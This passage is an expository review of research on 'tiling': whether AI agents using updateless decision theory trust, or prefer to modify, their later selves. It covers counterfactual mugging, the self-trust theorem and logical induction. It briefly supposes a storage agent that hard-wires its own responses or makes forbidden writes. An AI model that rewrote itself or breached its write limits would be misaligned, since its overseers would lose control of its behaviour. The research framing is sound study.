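The assumption about "whatever I choose" can fail too. Suppose the environment predicts the machine's action, gives a reward of 0 for that action and would give 1 for the other. The machine's expected reward is then 0 for whatever it chooses, but may be ½ for each particular action. A successor that forgets information causes a different problem, because the parent may have good reason to prefer its own judgement.

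### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues define trust without mentioning proofs or beliefs. One agent trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other agent, it does not prefer to do so. Whether it prefers to do so depends on which modifications are available. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves.

An agent that updates on what it learns can fail this test. In counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have handed over the $10 on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. After heads, paying just loses $10, so an agent that updates refuses. Before the flip, that agent would therefore want to change its later self.

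Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, instead chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues study two versions. A policy is a complete list of which action to take after each observation.

UDT 1.1 picks the whole policy with the highest expected utility. It tiles if utility depends only on the agent's effective behaviour, because any policy that includes self-modification is then no better than one that behaves the same way without it. This condition excludes, for instance, a rewrite whose only benefit is that the same choices use less electricity. The authors find the theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision in advance, so the agent never has to trust a choice it hasn't yet made.

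UDT 1.0 chooses its action for one observation at a time and treats its other choices as uncertain, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, without remembering its first choice, and earns $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. On the second try, it will press red if it assigns a probability above ⅔ to having pressed red the first time. Such an agent might prefer to turn itself into UDT 1.1.

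The paper's main theorem states that, under five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action:

- Limited self-modification: a self-modifying action changes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and the new response is not itself a self-modification.
- Fine-grained fairness: self-modification has the same expected utility as an outwardly identical action that changes nothing, given that the agent would respond in the new way anyway.
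- Faith in joint argmax: suppose the agent will make the other response whichever one belongs to the best pair of actions, without knowing which response that is. It expects at least as much from this as from the best pair it could name.
- Action coordination: the agent is certain that the best response on its own is also the best one in combination.
- Knowledge of the decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it need not know which actions this leads to.

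Suppose a storage machine considers hard-wiring its own response to a full disk. Let V be the expected utility of doing so.

1. By fairness, V is the value of pretending to hard-wire the response, given that the machine would respond that way anyway.
2. This is at most the value of the best pair consisting of an action now and a response to the full disk.
3. By faith in joint argmax, that value is at most what the machine expects if it acts well now and later responds with whatever belongs to the best pair.
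4. By action coordination, the response that belongs to the best pair is the one that UDT 1.0 will choose.
5. By knowledge of the decision procedure, the machine already knows that it will choose that way. So V is at most the value of its best action without self-modification.

The machine does not need to know its later response, so the self-trust theorem is consistent with the Vingean principle in that sense. The machine also doesn't need to prove that its later self's conclusions are true, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle. But the self-trust theorem guarantees much less than a proof of s. An agent whose utility function rewards forbidden writes would trust its successors just as much. The theorem also allows the machine to be indifferent, so it might still modify itself when it expects no loss.

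Demski and colleagues consider faith in joint argmax too strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is. Suppose the machine estimates that archiving old files when the disk is full is worth 7 and compressing them is worth 6. If it could instantly work out all the consequences of its beliefs, it would know that its rule will choose archiving, and would value "whatever my rule chooses" at 7. A machine with limited computing power might allow for mistakes in its later calculation and value it at only 5, in which case it would prefer to hard-wire archiving.

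The proof also requires a probability that can describe its own expectations. The authors suggest using Christiano's framework, but note that the theorem would still be unrealistic because the framework is computationally infeasible.

In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski (2026) describes the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* as an incremental improvement. The original theorem assumes that self-modifying actions have known and certain effects, while the follow-up assumes that every action has some subjective chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025) trace the follow-up to Garrabrant's suggestion that instances of UDT could communicate with one another.

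### Removing logical omniscience

Demski and colleagues found that logical induction is hard to combine with UDT, even though it seems a natural way to give UDT realistic uncertainty about its own calculations. UDT relies on the agent's initial beliefs, and a logical inductor's initial beliefs can be almost anything.

The authors hope that UDT can act as though it had updated whenever this is harmless, as it does in a variant of counterfactual mugging where the coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice flips. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, UDT uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, UDT ignores them and pays. The authors do not yet know how to get the same behaviour when the new information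 comes from calculation instead of observation.

Another obstacle is the size of the relevant observation, which for a machine that learns by thinking is its entire state of belief. On any day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a sentence listing all those prices is much longer than any of these sentences, so it has no price. In unpublished work, Sam Eisenstat proposed rules for assigning probabilities to such long sentences, so that each day's price changes count as an ordinary update on new evidence. The rules still allow an inductor to be certain that its prices will never change, in which case it gave probability 0 to every later change. An earlier attempt by Martín Soto and Demski to define UDT for logical inductors did not produce a tiling theorem either.

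MATS's *Abram Demski* describes a current project in which Demski sets UDT aside and returns to agents that update. One logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents AI progress, and the project studies when one should trust the other.

An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to remove the assumption of omniscience. It starts from the observation that the proof for UDT 1.0 uses faith in joint argmax only once in its chain of inequalities, so if that faith fails by at most ε, the agent prefers self-modification by at most ε. In the storage example, the machine undervalues its later choice by 2, so its preference for hard-wiring archiving cannot exceed 2.

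The manuscript then considers agents that face the same kind of decision repeatedly, and argues that the average error over all rounds tends to 0. But the average would tend to 0 even if the machine strictly preferred to modify itself on rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single permanent modification could end the chain.

The manuscript requires the agent to try every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently, in order to reach this result without assumptions about how the values of different actions fit together. For the storage machine, those combinations would include forbidden writes.
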